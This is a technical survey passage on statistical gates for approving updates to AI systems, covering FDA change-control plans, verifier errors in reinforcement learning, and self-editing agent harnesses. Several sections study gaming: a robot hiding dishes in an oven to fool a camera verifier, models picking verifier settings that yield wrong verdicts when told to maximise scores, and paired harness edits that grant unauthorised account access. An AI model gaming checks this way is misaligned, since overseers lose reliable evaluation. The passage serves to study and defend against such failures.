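Dividing a total permitted loss of 0.02 equally among 20 updates leaves 0.001 for each, and testing for such a small loss takes a very large number of cases. Suppose two versions disagree on 5% of cases and are equally good on average. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02 needs about 770 cases for an 80% chance of passing, while a margin of 0.001 needs about 309,000. Comparing each new version directly with the original enforces the same total with far fewer cases, although the number needed grows as new versions disagree with the original more often.

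Requiring strict improvement rules out permitted losses. The requirement has to apply to every important measure, because the alternating trades each improved one measure and still led to a decline. It also blocks changes that are useful for other reasons, such as a cheaper version with the same accuracy, and proving small gains takes many cases. For most medical software, comparing each update with all approved versions seems a better compromise.

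### When the patients change

All these tests use past patients to predict performance on future ones. If the population changes, an update that was better last month may be worse next month. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were on average worse than the version in use but better at certain times. With aACP-BAC, average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. When conditions changed but the updates were unacceptable at every point, aACP-BAC still worked. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either of their rules.

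Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed over the whole period. The patients sampled at each step must still be independent draws from the current population, with correct labels, but the population may change between steps. In the simplest case, the new assumption is that the average loss of any possible model $g$ changes by at most $V$ from one step to the next:

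$$\sup_g \left|\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\ell(g)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{t-1}}[\ell(g)]\right| \leq V.$$

Here $P_t$ is the population at step $t$, and $\ell$ is a loss between 0 and 1. The change may even be a response to the software, for example if doctors come to rely on it. But the evaluator has to choose $V$ in advance and cannot prove from past data that future changes will stay within it.

Feng's method, learning-to-approve (L2A), also lets the software abstain for a fixed penalty $\delta$, for instance by referring the patient to a doctor. L2A runs several approval strategies side by side, including blind approval, repeated tests and always abstaining. After each batch of patients, it multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\lambda \times \text{loss}}$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1.6$, the average value in the simulations, a strategy whose loss is 0.2 higher than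 another's at each step falls to 4% of the other's weight after ten steps. Because the result is a weighted blend of models, an update gains or loses influence gradually.

Always abstaining has a known loss of $\delta$, and a strategy that does worse than this loses weight. With suitable settings, Feng proves that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}_t] \;\leq\; \delta + \epsilon.$$

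The guarantee covers the average loss over $T$ steps, so it allows periods of high loss. It is also fairly loose. In the simulations, $\delta$ was the loss of the first approved model and $\epsilon$ was $0.6\delta$, so the average loss could be 60% higher than the first model's.

L2A performed much better than this bound. Feng tested it in four simulated settings, two with a changing population and two with a constant one. Repeated testing did well when the population was constant but poorly when it shifted after each approval. A more defensive strategy showed the opposite pattern. A version of L2A that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four settings.

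Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to simulate a program that predicts deaths in hospital and is retrained every three months. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. L2A and repeated tests both kept the average at about 0.08, and blind approval did slightly better at 0.075. These results are good evidence that locking a model is not always safe, but they do not show that L2A is better than ordinary testing. The shifts in these records were mild, partly because the dates had been randomly altered to protect privacy.

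### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA's 2019 proposal developed into the predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each. The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. According to the guidance's December 2024 version, breaking the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law.

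The 2024 version recommends test cases that represent the intended patients, generally come from different sites than the training data, and are inaccessible to developers while they build the software. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse a test set how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the cases. Any statistical guarantee depends on these procedures.

The manufacturer must choose its performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

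The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, and to assess the cumulative effect of all the changes. In one of its examples, an update to a patient monitor must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device. This prevents permitted losses of sensitivity from adding up beyond the margin. Comparing only the original and latest versions can still let the software slowly lose improvements made in between. aACP-BAC is designed to prevent this gradual loss.

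A valid test of this kind provides a statistical guarantee for a single update. The FDA leaves the margin, sample size and error rate to each plan, and in the 2024 version it does not ask for a limit on errors over a series of updates. A manufacturer could therefore follow its plan and still occasionally release a harmful update.

US law also limits drift from one product to another. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a reference only after the FDA clears it in a new application.

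The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor adverse events and performance after release. It suggests that plans cover how the manufacturer will detect changes in particular groups of patients, respond to unexpected problems and, where applicable, return devices to an earlier version. Monitoring can catch a shift that no earlier test could have measured, but only after some patients have used the software under the new conditions. In August, the FDA issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026).

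## Audit-First VAPO: guarantees when the verifier makes mistakes

The acceptance rules described so far treat the verifier's scores as correct. If the verifier marks failed chores as finished, the guarantees still hold for the reported scores, but the policy's true performance can fall.

### A clear counter and dishes in the oven

Suppose the kitchen robot has to move dirty dishes from the counter to the dishwasher, and the verifier is a camera that covers only the counter. The incumbent finishes 80 of 100 chores and leaves the dishes on the counter in the other 20. The candidate often pushes the dishes into the oven when the dishwasher is hard to open.

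| Policy | In the dishwasher | In the oven | On the counter | Reported score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Candidate | 70 | 25 | 5 | 95% | 70% |

The gate adopts the candidate because its reported score is 15 points higher, although its true score is 10 points lower. Testing on more chores would only make the evaluator more confident of the reported gain.

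Verifier errors do not always reverse a comparison. Suppose a verifier passes a fraction $a$ of failures and rejects a fraction $b$ of successes. A policy with true success rate $p$ then has an expected reported score of

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both policies and add up to less than 1, the better policy still has the higher expected score. With both at 10%, a true gain of 10 points becomes an expected measured gain of 8. The camera leads the gate to the wrong decision because its error rate depends on the policy. It passes none of the incumbent's 20 failures but 25 of the candidate's 30. A system that keeps every change with a higher reported score will tend to find verifier errors like this one, since hiding the dishes scores as high as putting them away.

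### Accept, appeal or abstain

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers problems and a verifier checks each answer. Training then makes passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely.

If the verifier passes a wrong answer, training pushes the model toward it. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026; also listed as *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?*) places a gate between the verifier and the training. This gate checks each proposed update separately, whereas Kintsugi's checks a whole candidate policy. An update is harmful if its direction is the opposite of the one the true label would give.

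The gate computes a trust score from signals such as the verifier's confidence, and compares it with two thresholds:

- If the score reaches the upper threshold, the gate accepts the update.
- If the score lies between the thresholds, the gate appeals to a second verifier from a different source. It accepts the update only if the second verifier agrees with the first and is confident enough.
- If the score is below the lower threshold, the gate abstains and the model does not learn from that answer. It also abstains if an appeal fails or the budget for appeals has run out.

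*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this design. It considers systems that can use either a noisy check that takes few resources or a reliable one that takes more, and shows that the best policies for a known population use two thresholds.

### Why a smaller update still points the wrong way

RLVR methods usually limit the size of updates, for instance with a cap or a penalty for moving far from the previous model. These limits reduce the damage from a harmful update but cannot make it helpful. Let $z$ be the true direction, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $y$ be the direction of the accepted update. If its size is $m > 0$, then

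$$\operatorname{sign}(z \cdot y\,m) = \operatorname{sign}(z \cdot y).$$

An update that makes a wrong answer more likely still does so when scaled down to a tenth of its size. Preventing the harm requires scaling the update to zero, which amounts to abstaining.

Limits on update size also shrink the good updates. Hu and colleagues replayed 1,280 simulated proposals with and without these limits. The limits cut the average update size by about a quarter, but the share of harmful updates stayed at 13.9%. The average net benefit fell from 0.103 to 0.089.

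### The order of labels and the bound

To certify a gate, Hu and colleagues use two separate sets of data and reveal the true labels last.

1. With the design data, which have no true labels, they draw up a finite family $G$ of rules with different thresholds.
2. They freeze the family, run every rule once on the certification data, and record each decision.
3. They reveal the true labels for the certification data and count the harmful updates that each rule accepted.

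If a rule used the labels to accept or reject updates, it could reject every harmful one. Its record would then be a poor guide to its performance in training, when no labels are available.

Let $b = 1$ if a rule accepts an update and $h = 1$ if it accepts a harmful one, with both 0 otherwise. Coverage, $C = \mathbb{E}[b]$, is the share of proposed updates that the rule accepts, and $R = \mathbb{E}[h]/\mathbb{E}[b]$ is the harmful share of those. The goal is to keep $R$ at or below a target $\rho$. Since

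$$\mathbb{E}[h - \rho b] = C(R - \rho),$$

it is enough to show that the mean of $h - \rho b$ is not positive. With $n$ certification records and a permitted error probability of $\delta$, the radius is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3|G|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A rule passes if the measured mean of $h - \rho b$ plus $r$ is at most 0, its coverage minus $r$ is above a set minimum, and its appeal rate plus $r$ is within budget. The formula contains $3|G|$ because each rule faces three tests and the error probability has to cover all of them, as in the correction for many candidates. The system uses the passing rule with the highest coverage. If no rule passes, it abstains from every update, so the model stays unchanged until a later certification succeeds.

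The decisions are not independent because appeals share a budget, so a run of difficult answers early on can leave no appeals for later ones. In 1967, Kazuoki Azuma extended Hoeffding's argument to such sequences by treating them one step at a time. Given everything that has happened so far, the next result's difference from its expected value averages zero, and the result lies in an interval of length one. Each step therefore contributes at most the same factor as in Hoeffding's argument, and the radius does not change. The bound covers the sequence of records in that certification stage, but not a future sequence.

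### Results on school mathematics

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They ran the training with three random seeds and a target of 0.08 for the harmful share, and measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Harmful share of accepted updates | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
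| Accept everything | 70.5% | 1.0000 | 0.0914 | 1.00 |
| Random selection | 69.8% | 0.4138 | 0.0956 | 1.01 |
| Certified rule without appeals | 73.2% | 0.3186 | 0.0748 | 1.04 |
| Second verifier on every answer | 73.5% | 0.7368 | 0.0671 | 1.38 |
| Audit-First VAPO | 74.1% | 0.4125 | 0.0697 | 1.16 |

Comparing VAPO with random selection separates the effect of choosing better updates from the effect of accepting fewer. Out of 1,000 proposed updates, accepting everything lets through 91 harmful ones. Random selection lets through 40, but only because it accepts fewer updates overall. VAPO accepts about as many updates as random selection, and 29 of them are harmful. When the two methods also had the same average update size, VAPO's harmful share was lower by 0.026 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.036). Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 70.1% for random selection. Most of the benefit therefore came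 from choosing better updates rather than from making fewer or smaller ones.

VAPO's advantage over using the second verifier on every answer is less clear. Its accuracy was 0.6 points higher, or about eight test problems, but its harmful share was also slightly higher. Its main advantage is that it uses the second verifier on fewer answers.

These results are hard to reconcile with the certificate. A rule passes the first test only if its measured values satisfy $C(\rho - R) \geq r$. With coverage of 0.4125 and a target of 0.08, the left side is at most 0.033, even if no accepted update is harmful. For a single rule and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing $r$ to 0.033 takes about 1,900 records. At the reported harmful share of 0.0697, passing the test takes about 113,000. Hu and colleagues list 512 calibration problems. If each supplies one record, $r$ is 0.063, so no rule with this coverage could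 pass and the system should have abstained from every update. Some of the main figures, including the accuracy of 74.1% and the coverage of 0.4125, also appear in an appendix as results for an earlier version of the controller. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the gate can select good updates than that the certificate works at this sample size.

In a test with several kinds of verifier error, Hu and colleagues report that the certificate's conditions held in 57 of 60 runs. The 5% failure rate equals the permitted rate, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 12%. In the hardest case, the second verifier often repeated the first one's mistakes, which raised the harmful share to 0.0791, just under the target.

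### A new certificate after every change

A certificate describes how often a gate was wrong about one model's answers when it used a particular verifier. Training changes the model's answers, and the model may start to produce a kind of wrong answer that the verifier tends to pass. A different verifier makes different mistakes. Hu and colleagues therefore let the old certificate lapse when the model or the verifier changes, and base the new one on fresh data. The permitted error probabilities of all the stages add up to at most $\delta$, like the error budget of a Statistical Gödel Machine.

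Audit-First VAPO tests whether the certificate needs renewal by moving from GSM8K to SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. With the old certificate, the harmful share was 0.1067, above the target and slightly worse than the 0.1038 from accepting everything. After recalibration on 200 SVAMP problems, it fell to 0.0737, and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.2%. This is good evidence that a gate's settings can fail to transfer even between similar tasks. However, the recalibration does not give a valid new certificate, because $r$ is about 0.10 with 200 records and no rule can pass when $r$ is above 0.08.

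Every renewal also needs trusted labels. These are easy to get for school mathematics, where problems come with answer keys, but a person might have to judge each household chore or written summary. People also make mistakes. In a blinded audit of 128 SVAMP examples, Hu and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 8.6%. If trusted labels were wrong that often, the errors would be as large as the harm the certificate is supposed to limit.

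Evaluators can find some verifier errors without trusted labels. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote answers without changing their mathematical meaning, then examined 307,420 verdicts from four widely used RLVR verifiers. If a verifier accepts an answer but rejects an equivalent one, at least one verdict must be wrong. When the original answer is known to be correct, the rejection is the mistake. This approach finds correct answers that a verifier rejects, but a harmful update can also come from a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

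Even a valid certificate limits only the share of harmful updates. It does not guarantee that the final model is better, and Hu and colleagues say that the final model's safety and any cumulative drift need separate evaluation. If the 7% of updates that are harmful all reinforce the same trick, the model may learn it.

### When several checks agree on a wrong answer

A second verifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each passes 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers pass both. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, 10% still pass both. For example, a second camera above the robot's counter would also miss the dishes in the oven.

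Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, studied this problem in programs that search for the equation behind a simulated physical process. Their verifier uses a numerical summary of the simulation to decide whether a library of candidate terms contains the right equation. The 12 permitted summaries differ in how many moments they sample and how many mathematical test functions they use. When a summary samples only seven moments, numerical error can look like missing physics.

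The choice of summary can therefore determine the verdict. Oikonomou and Raonic tested 1,500 cases in which the library contained the right equation. When they always chose the summary that scored highest under a formula that rewarded decisive verdicts, the verifier wrongly rejected the library in every case. They also asked three Claude language models to choose summaries. When the models were told to be accurate, their choices led to wrong verdicts in 2 to 7 of 180 cases, compared with 102 to 174 when they were told to maximize the score.

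Requiring four summaries to agree removed nearly all of these errors. Across 1,800 cases, including 300 in which the library was incomplete, the agreement rule gave 3 wrong verdicts and left 362 cases undecided, while always using one detailed summary gave 41 wrong verdicts and left 317 undecided. In the agreement rule's three errors, all four summaries used the same seven moments, so they shared the same flaw. Even a reference calculation with 49 moments was wrong in those cases. The single detailed summary did better on a second benchmark, where it was right in all 900 cases, while the agreement rule made no errors but left 255 undecided.

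Similarly, if several test banks use the same camera, their agreement reduces errors from the choice of chores but not errors from the camera.

### Calibrating on failures that scored well

A different response to verifier error is to find out how often wrong answers get high scores. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies this to a language model that writes up to ten successive versions of a program. Thirty visible tests score each version, and the system must decide when to release one. Seventy hidden tests determine whether a version is correct.

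Before using the system, they collect wrong programs that did well on the visible tests. If this pool contains $n$ failures with scores $R_1, \dots, R_n$, a new program with score $S_t$ gets the p-value

$$p_t = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_i \geq S_t\}}{n+1}.$$

The pool in the experiment held 170 failures, 24 of which had passed all 30 visible tests. A perfect score therefore gives a p-value of $25/171 \approx 0.146$, which is weak evidence. Adding easy failures with low scores to the pool would make the same result look more convincing than it is.

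The system then places bets based on these p-values, as in the betting tests for Statistical Gödel Machines, and releases a program when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 10 for $\alpha = 0.10$. In one task, the model's first version was wrong and every later one was correct. Each perfect score multiplied the wealth by about 1.56, and the system released the program on the seventh attempt.

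On 30 tasks that the model never solved, this rule released nothing. A rule based on the model's confidence released a wrong program on 77% of them, and one that required a stable, high score did so on 23%. Cho and Sun's rule released a program on 77% of the 148 tasks that the model solved at least once, and every released program was correct. But with only 30 unsolved tasks, the true rate of false releases could still be about 9.5%.

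Under the theorem, the chance of a release is at most $\alpha$ when the system cannot solve the task. The theorem assumes that on such a task, whatever has happened so far, the next score is no more likely to be high than a random score from the pool. A model that keeps submitting the same flawed program can break this assumption. In one task, wrong programs scored 0.967 in all ten attempts. Each attempt multiplied the wealth by about 1.19, bringing it to 5.5 by the tenth. At that rate, the system would have released a wrong program at the fourteenth attempt, so only the ten-attempt limit prevented the error.

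Cho and Sun also calculate how small calibration errors change the limit. If the distribution of p-values is off by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and one bet can multiply the wealth by at most $M$, the limit after $T$ steps becomes $\alpha(1 + M\varepsilon)^T$. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $M = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $T = 10$, the limit rises to 0.26.

An evaluator could calibrate a gate for policy updates in a similar way, by comparing each candidate's score with those of earlier candidates that scored well but turned out to be worse. Identifying those failures would still require a stronger check, such as the hidden tests. The evaluator would also have to rebuild the pool of failures whenever the source of candidates, the verifier or the kind of task changed.

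## Self-modifying agents: whether accepted gains hold on new tasks

A language model acts through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that revise their own harness while the model's weights stay fixed. Usually, a language model reads records of past runs and proposes an edit, a verifier scores the edited harness on a bank of tasks, and the system keeps the edit if the score rises. Kintsugi repairs its knowledge base this way, but its proof covers only the tasks in the bank, so experiments must test whether the gains extend to other tasks.

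Whether accepted gains hold depends on how new the test tasks are. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) measures gains separately on the tasks used for editing, on unseen examples from the same dataset, and on datasets from other sources. Most available evidence concerns unseen examples of familiar tasks.

### A held-out gate on four benchmarks

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, tested a gate that scores edits on tasks the editor has not seen. Their agent, RSEA, carries a short text with a general strategy, a list of skills and step-by-step procedures. In each round, the agent's language model attempts one set of tasks and rewrites the text, and RSEA scores the new version on a separate validation set. The search can continue from a version that ties with the current one, but RSEA saves a version for final use only if it beats the best validation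 score so far. If none does, the agent runs without added text.

The final tests used new instances from the same benchmarks, not new types of task or new environments.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | No added text | RSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134, with five random seeds | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% |
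| WebShop (mean score from 0 to 1) | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 |

Only ALFWorld shows a clear gain. One new rule was to use the desk lamp before examining an object, and success on examination tasks rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Success on cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. The overall gain is significant on a paired test (p = 0.015), but the test treats five runs of the same 134 tasks as separate cases, so it probably overstates the evidence.

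On τ-bench, the best validation score rose from 20% to 36%, but the agent solved 24 of the 60 test tasks with the text and 25 without it. On WebShop, the gate rejected every version, so both scores in the table come from the same policy and differ only by noise.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a loop with such a gate "cannot do worse than not evolving at all". This is true on the validation set, but they acknowledge that it may not hold on test tasks when the validation set is small. They also ran the loop on ALFWorld without held-out validation, choosing versions by their score on the tasks used for editing. The chosen version scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test tasks. The test score was 67.3% with the gate and 63.6% with no added text. Removing the gate made the bank score far too high as an estimate of performance on new tasks, but barely changed the policy's performance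 on them.

The case for a gate is stronger on WebShop. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps rewriting its notes without a held-out check, scored 70.7% on ALFWorld but only 0.136 on WebShop. Even a small validation set would probably have revealed a drop that large. However, Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful runs and also has no gate, had the best scores on both τ-bench and WebShop.

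All methods used the same language model on each benchmark and the same budget of runs. When Nguyen and colleagues also allowed repeated attempts at each ALFWorld task, RSEA solved 79.4%. Reflexion, a simpler method that retries a task with notes on its failures, solved 76.4%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### What 20 validation tasks can detect

A small validation set can still be useful if the gain is large. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. It had 98 tasks for learning, 20 for validation and 40 for testing, and each score was the mean of five runs. The gate accepted two rounds of changes, which raised test success from 66.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.5% for an agent with human-written guidance. A third round lowered the validation score from 88.0% to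 80.0%, so the gate rejected it and removed 52 new entries from the agent's knowledge base. That round would also have lowered the test score, to 75.5%. Validation and test therefore agreed on new tasks of the same kind, although the 4.5-point drop in the test score equals fewer than two of the 40 tasks and so only weakly supports the rejection.

A gate that uses 20 validation tasks, with only one run per task, can be very unreliable. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) ran such a gate on office tasks and included a control with an unchanged agent. In three comparisons, the unchanged agent's score fell from 45% to 40%, from 60% to 45% and from 55% to 30%. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, the difference between its scores on two runs of 20 tasks has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

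With this much noise, a system that tries many edits and keeps those with the highest scores will tend to keep edits that scored well by chance. Wang and colleagues call this the "Optimizer's Curse" in *SAGE*. Testing each accepted harness on new tasks exposes the problem, but by then the system may have built further edits on that harness.

### Rewriting the harness or simply trying again

Harness editing takes a lot of computation because every proposed version has to attempt the tasks. That computation could instead go toward more attempts with the original harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer.

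Each method had a budget of five rounds. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness. Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but each attempt builds on the last. Harness evolution revises one shared harness for all tasks, while harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. The table gives average success across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

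| Method | Final answer, no tests available | Solved at least once in five attempts, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Neither form of harness editing beat the best simple method when budgets were equal. In the first column, the model had to judge its own attempts, and the shared harness ended up slightly worse than the original. In the second column, the methods could use each task's own tests to guide their work and tell when they had succeeded.

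This comparison is somewhat unfair to harness evolution. A good harness is reusable, so it could help on a future task with a single attempt, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts on every task. A fairer comparison would test whether a single attempt succeeds more often with the new harness, especially on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for editing, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. Average success on the test tasks was 63.2% with the original harness and with the evolved one. Success rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. With two runs of the 34 tasks, the rise and the fall each amount to about one attempt.

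Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the editing tasks. No measurable gain carried over, but the gain was small to begin with. When the same 89 tasks were used for both editing and testing, success on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. That 2.1-point gain could be mostly noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unchanged harness differed by 2.5 points between two parts of the study. The held-out test was also too small to rule out a real improvement of a few points. An equally plausible explanation is that the harness could help only a little on these tasks. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve.

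Even a gain on new tasks may come from extra computation rather than general improvement. For example, an edited harness may tell the model to check its answer three times, which helps on any task but uses more computation. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides measured gains into overfitting, extra computation at the time of use, and a remainder, which is the most that could be general improvement. In many settings, overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain. An evaluator should therefore compare the new harness with the old one on held-out tasks and allow both the same amount of computation per task.

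### Games where rewriting the harness helped

Harness editing did much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. Wang and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how efficiently the agent plays compared with humans. Within a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness during play. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and keeping track of routes. When they could revise only their memory, Opus averaged 59.3 and Terra 25.9, so the new tools and skills accounted for a substantial part of the gain.

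Gains were smaller on five simulation and strategy games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. With 12 hours per game, harness editing raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

The simple baseline had an equal budget in these comparisons, and the gains on ARC-AGI-3 are large. But Wang and colleagues scored each agent on the same game for which it had edited its harness, so the gains show adaptation to that game and don't measure performance on new ones. This is enough for someone who only wants to win the current game, but anyone who wants to reuse the edited harness later would need to test it separately.

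*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) tested a system that edits its own harness on BALROG, a collection of text games. When the system edited and tested its harness on the same tasks, progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four game environments. For two sets of puzzles, Zhou held out 20% of the tasks and reports "best-test" scores of 0.98 and 1.00. These suggest that the harness also worked on new puzzles of the same kind, although the best of several test scores tends to overstate typical performance. In NetHack, a much harder game, the edits brought no improvement. Zhou attributes this to the limits of the underlying model.

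### SkillCycle's two-stage rule

*SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that changes both a language model and a library of written skills. The library guides the model during training, with the aim that the model will later succeed without it. After each round of training, the system holds the model fixed and revises the library.

A proposed edit first faces a targeted test on relevant tasks. In the ALFWorld version, the system runs the model with and without the edit from the same starting points. For each affected family of tasks $f$, let $G_f$ be the number of failures that become successes and $L_f$ the number of successes that become failures. The edit passes if

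$$\sum_f (G_f - L_f) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad G_f \geq L_f \text{ for every affected family } f.$$

The system puts the edits that pass into a new library, then compares that library as a whole with the old one. For the larger WebShop model, the new library had to succeed in more episodes, score at least as high on average, lose no successes on products specified by color, fit, shape or size, and produce no technical errors. In one case both libraries succeeded in 295 of 384 episodes, so the system kept the old one.

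Li and colleagues describe these rules as "empirical acceptance criteria, not significance tests". On ALFWorld, two of ten proposed edits passed, one with seven gains and five losses and the other with seven gains and three losses. If an edit has no effect, gains and losses are equally likely, and results at least this favorable occur 39% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. With the numbers of changed outcomes that Li and colleagues observed, nearly four of ten edits with no effect would pass on average. The rule can still filter out edits that do obvious harm, such as one with four losses and no gains, but passing it is weak evidence of an improvement.

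Li and colleagues ran the final ALFWorld evaluation on 128 tasks that they had kept out of the targeted tests. These were new instances from the six familiar families. The table compares four training methods after three rounds, with the model always working without the skills.

| Training | ALFWorld, held-out tasks | WebShop, development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without skills | 55.0% | 63.5% |
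| Fixed skills | 48.6% | 63.3% |
| Skills revised once | 52.3% | 72.9% |
| SkillCycle | 53.6% | 74.7% |

On the held-out ALFWorld tasks, revising the skills worked better than leaving them fixed, but ordinary reinforcement learning without skills did slightly better than both. All four methods had the same budget for training the model, but revising the skills took additional computation. Over a longer run with a larger model, SkillCycle's ALFWorld success rate rose from 67.4% to 82.5%. The model was also learning throughout that run, so the rise does not show how much the accepted edits contributed.

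The WebShop gains are larger, but Li and colleagues measured them on 128 development tasks rather than held-out ones, and results on the official test set are still to come. These appear to be the same tasks that the library gate used. Both evaluations used the same three random seeds, and the gate's 295 successes match the final score for the model with its skills. The WebShop column is therefore best read as a bank score. The table also compares models of different sizes, so the contrast between its columns could have several causes.

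### Edits that pass alone and fail together

SkillCycle has a second stage because edits can interact. Suppose one edit makes the kitchen robot leave the dishwasher door open while it collects dishes, and another makes it take the shortest path across the room. Either edit alone saves time, but with both, the robot walks into the open door.

If edits $A$ and $B$ change performance by $a$ and $b$ separately, their combined effect is

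$$a + b + i_{AB},$$

where $i_{AB}$ is the interaction. With $a = b = 0.02$ and $i_{AB} = -0.06$, two helpful edits together make the policy worse by 0.02. If an evaluator tests each edit against the same incumbent and then merges them, neither test measures $i_{AB}$. Installing $A$ before testing $B$ solves this problem for tasks on the bank, but the bank may contain no task in which both edits matter.

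Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such interactions between changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. In a simple example, one edit adds Bob to a group that may use any bank account in the agent's memory, and another adds an account to that memory. Neither edit alone gives Bob access to the account, but together they do.

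To find real cases, Zhang and colleagues ran a language model with the original harness, with each edit alone and with both edits. They counted a failure only if each edit on its own was safe and kept the agent useful. On the three benchmarks they found 22 failures among 157 eligible pairs, 2 among 11 and 19 among 1,243. They also found 18 failures that needed three edits, where every single edit and every pair was safe, so checking every pair is not enough. They constructed these combinations for the study, so the rates do not show how often a running system would encounter such failures.

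Testing every combination of edits soon becomes impractical, since twenty accepted edits form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of edits that might interact, and check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. Their monitor checked 20% to 34% of proposed actions and reduced the rate of these failures to at most 1.27% on each benchmark.

A test of the whole merged harness is a reasonable minimum for checking ordinary performance. Wei and colleagues add that the test should use fresh tasks if earlier validation results influenced the edits or the choice of which to merge. A capacity limit like the one in the Two-Gate rule is one way to avoid needing fresh tasks.

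### A condition for reliable adoption

In these experiments, an edit often repairs some failures but breaks some tasks that used to work, and the theory by Cai and colleagues starts from this problem. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, likewise found that adapting to new tasks can gradually degrade earlier abilities, whether the agent changes its workflow, skills, memory or model.

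Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate over the whole population of tasks. Let $L$ be the amount that changes on failed tasks add to overall performance, and let $R$ be the average change on tasks where the incumbent succeeds. (A task that the incumbent solves only sometimes counts partly in each group.) Then

$$\mu(K') - \mu(K) = L + (1-Z)R.$$

If the average size of the changes on previously successful tasks is at most $\delta$, then $R$ cannot be lower than $-\delta$. The candidate is therefore better overall whenever

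$$L > (1-Z)\,\delta.$$

Suppose an agent fails 30% of tasks and $\delta = 0.05$. The largest possible harm is $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$, so to guarantee a net gain, the edit has to repair failures on more than 3.5% of all tasks, or about 12% of the tasks the agent fails.

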